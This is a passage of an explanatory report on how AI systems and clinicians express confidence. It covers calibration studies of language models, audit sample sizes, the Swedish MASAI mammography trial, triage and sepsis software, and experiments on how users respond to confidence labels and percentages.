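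Rewording a condition can also change the label a model gives it. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models judged whether an automated checker could verify various conditions. When researchers reworded conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of the borderline ones and 5% of those on which all the models had agreed. If each category has its own recommended action, such a rewording could change the advice.

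When a model often reports the same round number, a small change in a category's boundary can move many of its answers. In tests by Dai and Wang, GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of exactly 95 for 42% of questions. Those answers would all fall in the top category if it were defined as "95% or more", but in a lower one if it were defined as "above 95%". Before setting the boundaries, a developer should look at the scores the model reports, and also consider how much errors harm users and how much effort checking takes.

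### Attaching the words

A developer can attach a fixed phrase to each category or let the model choose its own. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested the second option with 13 models on 11 datasets. They required a model to use a phrase such as "probably" consistently, but not necessarily as people use it. For each phrase, they averaged how often repeated answers agreed with the sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the agreement for new sentences.

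The predictions worked fairly well on similar questions but less well on other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, but that model's phrases all meant nearly the same thing, which made prediction easy and the phrases uninformative. Many models seemed to rank their phrases consistently, but this was partly because they were surest when they didn't hedge. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

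Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to predict which of a model's answers were right. With GPT-4o, the predictions beat two standard methods on a set of science questions but did worse than chance on school mathematics. They then learned a value for each phrase from the model's own record of right and wrong answers, which generally gave better predictions.

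A learned value helps software that reads the model's answers, but it doesn't help a person who reads "possible" in its ordinary sense. It is safer for the software to add the phrase and its number from a fixed table after recalibration. The developer should also stop the model from adding its own certainty phrases, because otherwise an answer labelled "moderate confidence" might begin with "There is no doubt that".

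### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

Readers interpret expressions of certainty differently, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase by a distribution showing how strongly people associate it with each probability from 0 to 1. The distributions for radiologists come from a survey of how they interpret the phrases.

Suppose half of the distribution for "likely" lies between 60% and 80% and half between 80% and 100%. Each "likely" report then counts as half a case in each range. For "very likely", suppose a quarter lies in the lower range and three quarters in the upper. If radiologists use each phrase 100 times, and are right 70 times with "likely" and 90 times with "very likely", the upper range contains 50 + 75 = 125 cases. They are right in 35 + 67.5 = 102.5 of these, or 82%. If the phrases convey an average probability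 of 90% in this range, the radiologists are overconfident there by 8 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then calculate how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another, and they use an algorithm to find the best set of replacements for reducing it. One replacement might be changing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe". A penalty discourages large changes in how often each phrase appears, so that the reports stay informative.

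They tested the method on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". For edema (fluid in the lungs), the method recommended changing "present" and "likely" to "may". When the researchers changed the wording by computer, the calibration error fell on reports held back for testing. Nobody has shown that radiologists would accept such advice or could follow it.

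The team also tested language models, which chose from 12 phrases. GPT-4o had proposed both the phrases and their distributions. The table gives the calibration error on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

| Model | Stated probabilities | Phrases | Phrases after remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

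The phrases were much better calibrated than the numbers, but most of this advantage disappeared after recalibration. Platt scaling reduced the errors of the stated probabilities to between 0.03 and 0.12. On easier science questions, remapping made the phrases of GPT-4o and Claude very slightly worse. The models did better with GPT-4o's definitions than with definitions from a survey of people, so the best definitions for a model may not be the ones readers have in mind.

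### The audit calculation

A developer can audit an AI system's categories much as radiologists audit BI-RADS, using a random sample of the answers in each one.

Suppose the promise is that at most 2% of "high confidence" answers are wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 149. An auditor who checks 149 independent cases and finds no errors can therefore support the promise with 95% confidence. With 30 cases and no errors, the auditor could support only an error limit of about 10% at the same confidence level.

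The auditor needs more cases if some answers are wrong.

| Errors found | Cases needed to support "at most 2% wrong" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |

The auditor must choose a row before starting. An auditor who finds an error in the first 149 cases and then continues to 236 has given the category two chances to pass, so the confidence is below 95%.

A good category can easily fail the smallest audit, which allows no errors in 149 cases. If 1% of its answers are wrong, half the promised limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A developer who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample. If a developer audits 20 categories this way and their error rates are all just above 2%, about one will pass by chance.

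The cases also have to be independent. Khaitan and colleagues report that one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three, so the nine successes came from at most six separate pieces of work. Likewise, an auditor learns much less from 149 questions about the same contract than from one question about each of 149 contracts.

### Rare categories, hidden groups and changes

The best way to divide a sample between categories depends on what the sample is for. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits that took random answers from each band of stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 2.5 percentage points if checks were divided in proportion to band size, and 4.6 if every band got the same number. But proportional division gives a category with 2%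 of answers only 4 of the 200 checks, far too few to test a promise about that category.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported a confidence of 0.9 or more in 1.9% of its runs on the satellite questions, so collecting 149 such answers would take about 7,800 runs. If that is too many, the developer can merge the category with its neighbour or promise less.

A category shared by several groups can meet its error limit overall but exceed it for one of them. If 900 answers about adults have an error rate of 1% and 100 about children have an error rate of 10%, the overall rate is 1.9%, which meets the 2% limit. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that a model trained to give calibrated probabilities had a calibration error of 2.0% overall, but 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions. To support the 2% limit separately for each of ten groups, an auditor needs at least 1,490 cases in total.

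A correction to one model's confidence scores can make a replacement model's scores less accurate. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was underconfident by 6.8 percentage points in June 2026 and that GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated in July. If a developer had added 6.8 points to GPT-5.5's scores and kept the correction after switching to GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model's scores would have been about 7 points too high.

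The same model can also perform worse when its users work differently. Sánchez asked models the same questions with either just the documents that contained the answer or a whole folder of material. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% with the full folder. An audit that used only the relevant documents would be of little use to an office that uploads everything. A new model or a new kind of user therefore calls for a new audit, even if the labels stay the same.

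### Answers whose truth nobody learns

Often the auditor can't choose which answers to check, because the correct answer becomes known only in some cases. Reviewers may look only at answers marked "low confidence" and miss the errors among the confident ones. Suppose a category contains 1,000 answers, and the truth is known for 300, of which 294 were right. Those 300 are 98% accurate, but the other 700 could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy of the whole category could be anywhere from 29.4% to 99.4%. If the 300 were a random sample, the auditor could give a much narrower range. If they came from user reports, they would leave out errors that nobody noticed.

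Having another AI model judge the unchecked answers rarely reduces the number of human checks needed. In the study by Choi and colleagues, it did so for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions, and for none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. People would still have to check some answers to measure the judge's mistakes, and for this pair that took about four times as many human checks as auditing GPT-5.5 directly.

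Reviewers cannot verify some answers, such as a forecast about a treatment the patient never had. A developer can still assign these answers to a category based on similar cases, but should label them as unaudited and leave them out of the published error rate.

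## AI risk categories that trigger an action

Some hospitals already use an AI score to decide the next step in a patient's care. Usually the score determines how staff handle the case, such as how many radiologists read an image or how soon a doctor sees the patient, and a person still decides on the treatment.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden, which compared two ways of reading mammograms in about 106,000 randomly assigned women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each examination, as is standard in Europe. For the other half, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

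*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports an interim analysis that covered 39,996 women screened with AI. If an examination's score was 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas on the images. It flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

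| AI score | Who read the examination | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One radiologist | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One radiologist, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two radiologists, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Flagged (part of score 10) | Two radiologists, told to recall by default | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

The program gave no score for the other 306 women, who had standard double reading.

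Radiologists still examined the images of women with low scores, and found 36 cancers among those with scores of 1 to 9. If the program had cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, radiologists would have had 30,464 fewer examinations to read, but screening would have missed up to six of those cancers.

Radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 flagged women (39%), although recall was the default. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 recalls to the AI group's total of 861, a 35% increase. The interim analysis can't show whether any of the 301 had a cancer that appeared later, but letting radiologists overrule the flag prevented many false alarms.

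The scores are ranks, unlike BI-RADS categories, which have stated probabilities. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in Sweden only 7% got a 10. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a similar approach at a US clinic, where researchers counted the top 10% of scores from another program, Mirai, as high risk, largely because the clinic could manage that workload. A cut-off chosen this way suits the staff available, but the risk it represents can change when the women screened or the equipment change. When Google's mammography program ran at 12 British screening sites, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

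### Results of the trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the trial's main results. The trial counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The counts in the table are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

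| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% drop in interval cancers was not. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had planned the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded.

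The AI group had 65 more cancers, even though the groups were almost the same size. Radiologists found 76 more at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the difference. If screening had missed them, some of the extra cancers might have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, or never have caused harm. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78% (338 of 431). So the higher sensitivity doesn't by itself show that women were better off.

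The reduction in work was much clearer. In the interim analysis, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues did not measure how much time this saved.

### Why the trial doesn't compare categories with probabilities

In the AI group, most examinations had one reader instead of two, and radiologists saw the scores, marks and flags. Any of these differences could have affected how many cancers they found. No group used the same software with the risk shown as a percentage.

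The researchers expected the scores to help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations, knowing that cancer was rare among them, and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. In Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, Lång describes a plan to test this by running the program on the control group's examinations. The team can then compare how radiologists read similarly scored examinations with and without AI.

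Even that analysis won't settle whether radiologists should see a category or a probability. Researchers would need to show some radiologists a category and others a probability, while keeping the software and the reading rules the same. The program would need a cut-off in either case to decide whether an examination gets one reader or two, but it can apply the cut-off and still show the radiologist an exact number.

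### The same software without a fixed action

Johns Hopkins, a US university hospital, uses a slightly later version of Transpara differently. The program labels each mammogram "low", "intermediate" or "elevated" risk, and one radiologist reads it and decides whether to recall the woman. The label doesn't change who reads the images, and it has no default action attached.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels on 24,427 mammograms with the developer's expected rates. The table shows how many cancers radiologists detected per 1,000 examinations. Biopsy clips are small markers that doctors leave in the breast after a biopsy.

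| Label | Developer's expected rate | No surgery or clips | Earlier breast surgery | Biopsy clips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Elevated | 167 | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

In every group, cancer was more common at each higher risk label, but the developer's expected rates were wrong. Even among women with no surgery or clips, the expected rate fell outside the confidence interval of the observed rate for all three labels, though only just for "elevated". Among women with surgery or clips, an "elevated" label meant cancer about a third as often as it did among the others. The program sometimes marked clips and old scars as suspicious. If the hospital had recalled everyone with an "elevated" label, women with surgery or clips would have had about 19 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about 6 for the rest.

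An earlier study by Ambinder's team found no significant improvement in recall rate or cancer detection after the hospital introduced the program. One reason may be that the program's results did not trigger a fixed action, but the Swedish and American screening programmes differ too much for a direct comparison.

A label can also cover too many people to prompt any action. In the Johns Hopkins study, 18 women had cancers that the radiologist missed at screening. The program had marked the right spot in three of them, and all three examinations had the label "intermediate". About a third of the examinations without cancer had the same label, and a radiologist could hardly recall all those women for more tests.

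### Emergency triage and chest X-rays

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, usually on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied software that recommends a level to the triage nurse, who can choose another. The software uses information such as the patient's age, vital signs and main complaint to estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. High probabilities of the first two outcomes lead to level 1 or 2, and the probability of admission determines whether other patients get level 3, 4 or 5.

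Each level affects the patient's care. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get immediate attention, and those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area. After three US emergency departments introduced the software, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the software.

The analysis compared the periods before and after the software arrived, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Its measures were also limited to money and speed, and a shorter stay doesn't show that the extra patients sent to the fast track belonged there. An audit of the levels would have to follow what happened to those patients. It couldn't rely on a single error rate, because the levels draw on three different outcomes.

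In England, the LungIMPACT trial tested a simpler action, which was to have software flag abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists could read them sooner. The trial ran in five NHS trusts and changed nothing else in the patients' care, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led it. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but patients did not get a diagnosis significantly sooner. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026).

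A typical patient with lung cancer in the AI group waited 44 days for a diagnosis, so the 13 hours saved were only about 1% of the wait. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hospitals shouldn't use the software to reorder X-rays in this setting. Even a flag that works as planned can achieve little if most of the delay comes later.

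### What regulators require

The Sepsis ImmunoScore is software that estimates whether a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or will soon develop it. According to FDA documents, it uses up to 22 items from the patient's record to produce a score and one of four risk categories. The agency authorized it in April 2024, and under the rule for this type of software, it must not be the only factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis (RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN230036*).

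In the main test of the categories, the share of patients with sepsis had to rise from each category to the next, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. The confidence intervals for "low" and "high" could not overlap, nor could those for "medium" and "very high", but those for neighbouring categories could. The test didn't require any category to match a stated probability.

*FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* gives likelihood ratios of 0.1 for the low-risk category, 0.5 for medium, 2.1 for high and 8.3 for very high. A "very high" result is therefore 8.3 times as common among patients with sepsis as among those without it. In a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, a patient in that category has about a 67% chance of having it, but the chance falls to about 30% in a ward where only 5% have it. A hospital that wants to attach an action to "very high" needs to know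 how common sepsis is among its own patients.

In the US, some software that supports clinicians' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must support the clinician's judgement and not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk probability or score for a specific disease did not qualify. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the FDA dropped this statement from its new guidance in January 2026, and that it will also leave some software that gives a single recommendation unregulated, though it could reverse that decision.

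The FDA still oversees software that makes urgent predictions, such as the risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. It also still oversees most decision support for patients and their caregivers, according to CITI Program, a training provider. An assistant that tells patients whether to take a dose would therefore probably count as a medical device, whether it showed a percentage or a category.

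### A scale for medication questions

Suppose a developer wants an AI assistant to answer patients' questions about their medicines, with an action-linked category on each answer. The developer first has to define the event, which here is a harmful error. An answer counts as a harmful error if two pharmacists who see the conversation and the patient's medication record agree that following it could cause harm that correct advice would have avoided, including harm from something the answer left out.

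The ranges below are illustrative, and a real developer would have to test them.

| Category | Chance of a harmful error | Action for the user | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Incomplete, more information needed | Not assigned | Give the missing facts, or ask a pharmacist | How often users get a final category, and how often the missing facts change the answer |
| 1: Ready to use | Up to 1% | Follow the answer | Pharmacists review a random sample |
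| 2: Confirm first | Above 1%, up to 10% | Ask a pharmacist before acting | The same review, and how many users asked a pharmacist |
| 3: Not reliable | Above 10% | Take the question to a pharmacist or doctor; the assistant withholds its answer | Pharmacists review a sample of the withheld answers |

The assistant should bypass the scale when it sees signs of an emergency, such as a possible overdose, because the user needs urgent help no matter how confident the assistant is in its answer.

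Category 0 is for questions that nobody could answer safely as asked. If a user writes, "I missed my tablet this morning. Should I take it now?", the answer depends on which medicine it is and when the next dose is due. The assistant would assign category 0 and ask for both facts. Once it has them, it might move the answer to category 1.

The assistant could use a checklist of required facts for each type of question, but a short checklist can omit an important fact, as the appendicitis rule did. The auditors should therefore look for category 1 answers that were wrong because the assistant never asked about such a fact, for example the user's kidney disease.

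Suppose the assistant gets 10,000 questions and puts 2,000 of them in category 0. The other 8,000 might look like this.

| Category | Answers | Harmful errors | Pharmacist checks per error caught, if users checked every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 30 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 60 | 25 |
| 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 |

The scale directs users to a pharmacist when a check would help most, but it works only if they go. If half of the users in category 2 skip the check and follow the answer, 30 of that category's errors get through, as many as in the whole of category 1. Auditing only the assistant's answers would not show how many users skipped the check.

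### What radiology supplies

Breast imaging has one main outcome, cancer, and a pathologist can usually confirm it from a tissue sample. Two pharmacists, however, may disagree about whether an AI's answer was harmful, so the developer would have to measure their agreement before trusting the error rates. The problem is bigger for a general assistant, because a wrong date in an essay, a bug in a program and a bad legal argument have no outcome in common. A single "high confidence" label would average over very different kinds of mistake. A developer could write a separate scale for each task, but only where experts can agree on what counts as an error.

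Radiologists also choose from a few actions, such as routine screening, follow-up, more imaging and biopsy. Medication questions are similar, since most users can follow the answer, ask a pharmacist or wait. In other areas, the right action depends on how the user wants to use the answer. Someone who asks when a contract expires may be curious or about to sue, and the assistant often can't tell which. A general assistant could still recommend checking a particular document, but it couldn't link every category to one fixed action.

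People who use radiology categories at work can learn them. In the Swedish trial, 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. A patient may use a medication assistant once and never see the scale explained, and patients often read even familiar certainty phrases differently from radiologists. The assistant should therefore write out the action in full ("Ask a pharmacist before you take this") rather than expect patients to remember what category 2 means.

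Radiologists eventually learn about many of their mistakes. The Swedish researchers checked cancer registries and patients' records, and followed the women for two years after screening. Medication assistants have no such registry. A user who feels ill after taking a wrong dose may blame the illness being treated, and one who comes to no harm will never report the error. Regular pharmacist reviews can replace some of this feedback, but reviewers can judge only what the user told the assistant and what the records contain, and nobody reviews most answers from general assistants.

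US law requires a standard assessment in every mammography report, and the ACR maintains the definitions. The FDA would regulate a medication assistant that counts as a medical device. But the sepsis software passed its main test by ranking patients correctly, so a regulator would have to ask for further evidence if it wanted "up to 1%" to be accurate. No comparable body defines or checks categories for an assistant that helps with essays or household repairs.

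A medication assistant could therefore meet most of these conditions if somebody paid for the reviews. A general assistant could meet them only for certain tasks. For other tasks, a label resembling a BI-RADS category would imply checks that nobody had done.

### Users with different costs

The 1% limit for category 1 suits a user for whom a harmful error would be 100 times as bad as the trouble of asking a pharmacist. For someone taking a medicine with little margin between a useful dose and a toxic one, an error might be 1,000 times as bad. That user should check any answer with more than a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, probably including most answers in category 1. Someone who has a question about a vitamin and lives two hours from a pharmacy might consider an error only 20 times as bad, and could reasonably follow answers with a risk of up to 5%.

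The assistant can change the recommended action for these users without changing the category, as BI-RADS has allowed since 2013. An answer about the high-risk medicine would stay in category 1 but come with advice to confirm it first. Moving it to category 2 would distort that category's error rate.

The conversation usually includes the name of the medicine, so the developer can set a stricter default for dangerous ones. It rarely includes how far the user lives from a pharmacy. Showing the estimated risk beside the category would help users account for such circumstances, if the developer has enough data to support the number. A claim of "at most 0.1%" would need about 3,000 reviewed answers with no harmful errors.

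### Developers who gain from favourable labels

A developer may want as many answers as possible in category 1, because people prefer an assistant that they don't have to check. In the example, category 1 had 30 harmful errors in 6,000 answers, or 0.5%. If the developer moved 700 answers there from category 2, and 4% of them (28) had harmful errors, category 1 would have 58 errors in 6,700 answers, or 0.87%. The category would still be within its stated limit of 1% on average, but users would be advised to follow 28 more answers with harmful errors.

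An audit of the whole category would miss this, so the auditors would also need to review the answers just inside the boundary separately and apply the 1% limit to them. They should choose the sample themselves and define a harmful error before they see any answers. Otherwise, a developer could improve its results by choosing easy questions or counting only the worst mistakes.

A developer worried about lawsuits might instead put nearly every question in category 2 or 3 and tell users to ask a pharmacist. The error rate in category 1 would look excellent, but the assistant would be of little use and pharmacists would get many needless calls. The developer could also put difficult questions in category 0, because it has no error rate. In breast screening, overusing category 0 raises the recall rate, which auditors already watch. An assistant's developer should likewise have to publish the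 share of questions in each category and how many of those in category 0 were ever answered.

Hospitals that buy AI software can also have a stake in the labels. Levin and colleagues estimate that if triage software made a crowded emergency department 5% more efficient, the hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for it without losing money. Several of these researchers work for companies in the Danaher group, which makes medical technology. The software appeals to hospitals partly because it sends more patients to the fast track, so the hospital and the supplier could both gain from labels that understate patients' urgency. Someone with no share in that gain should check how often patients at levels 4 and 5 turn out to need intensive care.

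## What people do when an AI shows a label or a percentage

A label or percentage beside an AI's answer is useful if it helps people accept right answers and check or reject wrong ones. Few experiments measure whether it does. Most measure how much people say they trust the AI or how accurate they think it is.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two formats. The participants were 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right and which of six versions each person saw.

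| Version | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "High" label under the answer | "Low" label under the answer |
| Bubble | The same, in a separate chat bubble | The same, in a separate chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Wording, with source icons | For example, that plant experts agree | For example, that few sources agree |
| Source icons only | No confidence shown | No confidence shown |
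| No indicator | No confidence shown | No confidence shown |

Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label than with a percentage (d = 0.13, meaning the averages differed by 0.13 standard deviations). A randomly chosen person who saw the label would have about a 54% chance of being more trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw the percentage, where 50% would mean no difference. Neither format differed significantly from showing no indicator. On perceived accuracy, no two versions differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

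The version no longer affected people's trust once they learned whether the answer was right. They then trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (d = 1.94).

The confidence level shown also had a small effect. Across the four versions that displayed one, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount, so they could barely tell them apart. A better format would widen the gap between ratings of high- and low-confidence answers, but the researchers found no significant evidence that labels or percentages did this.

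### Why more trust isn't better reliance

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. With one format for showing confidence, people accept 90 answers, 72 right and 18 wrong. With another, they accept 76, 72 right and 4 wrong. People trust the AI more with the first format, but they rely on it better with the second because they accept fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones.

The chatbot experiment couldn't measure this difference. The researchers varied confidence independently of accuracy, so high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, and participants had no decision to make. *Engaging with AI* (2025) has a similar limit. People rated an AI as more accurate after it had shown them its confidence levels (p = 0.039), but this is an improvement only if the higher rating was closer to the AI's actual accuracy.

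None of the labels in the chatbot experiment recommended a graded action either. The low-confidence wording included advice to double-check the plant and physics answers, but that version also had source icons, so the advice was not the only difference. The medical answers included advice to consult a professional both when the dose was right and when it was wrong.

The AI's stated confidence also affected how people reacted when they learned whether an answer was right. On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones, and it fell most when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable for this reason, but understating confidence would also lead people to check good answers needlessly.

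### What people think a percentage means

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, and most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the percentage referred to. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

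People can interpret "85%" in different ways, and their interpretation affects what they do. Someone who thinks it means that 85% of the answer is accurate will look for the inaccurate part, and someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may not look for errors at all. A developer could avoid some of this confusion by writing "85% chance that this answer is correct". The word "high" needs the same explanation, but people may be less likely to notice that it is ambiguous.

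Participants often found a label sufficient for simple questions, but they wanted a number for complicated or important ones. One wanted 100% confidence in an answer about a drug, which no system could justify.

Interviewees preferred percentages, but people in the experiment trusted labels more. This may be because "85%" shows a 15% chance of error that "high confidence" leaves out. People might want that information and still trust the answer less after seeing it.

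In a separate survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

### What models know and what users think they know

People often have to judge an AI's confidence from its prose alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model assigned to it.

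In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well the models' probabilities and the users' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Model's own probabilities | Users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

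The users did only a little better than chance. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey it. These models are old now, and newer ones may produce different explanations.

In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and users' estimates rose with each step. They also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If a developer adds a "low" confidence label to a long, fluent answer, the length may therefore weaken the label's effect.

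The researchers had varied the phrases without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what matched phrases would do, they reanalyzed only the cases where a low, medium or high phrase happened to fit the model's probability. In those cases, users' estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for using a three-level scale instead of ordinary prose, but nobody in the experiment used a system with matched phrases throughout, and the researchers did not compare the phrases with percentages.

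Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice tests, participants also had to choose an answer, and they agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the AI was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the user can only guess at a better one. A recommended action, such as asking a pharmacist, could help in these cases.

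### Showing uncertainty for each part of an answer

A single label or percentage for a whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed displays with 192 people in four equal groups. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that got four right. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

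One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and another saw a bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a percentage for each reasoning step. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| The whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
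| Each reasoning step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays significantly improved how often people answered correctly. Highlighting words made people more likely to agree with the AI, even though showing uncertainty is partly meant to make them cautious. Showing uncertainty for whole answers or for reasoning steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

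The clearest change was that people checked answers less when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when the AI showed no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, which would mean they were relying on the AI's account of its own weaknesses.

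Checking a right answer wastes time, so less checking isn't always worse. People who saw the diagram searched the web for 16% of the questions the AI got right and 34% of those it got wrong. Without any uncertainty display, how often people checked didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. But better-directed checks didn't produce more correct answers in this study, perhaps because the questions were hard and the AI was often overconfident. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got only half of the questions right.

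Each display had its own visual design and method of estimating uncertainty, so the results can't show whether the level of detail, the diagram or the accuracy of the estimates caused the changes. No group saw a category such as "low confidence".

### A forecast range with a confidence label

Some reports need to give both a risk and how far to trust it. For example, software might estimate a 25% risk from a blurred image and report low confidence in that estimate. Here the label adds information to the percentage, unlike in "high (0.97)", where it only restates the number.

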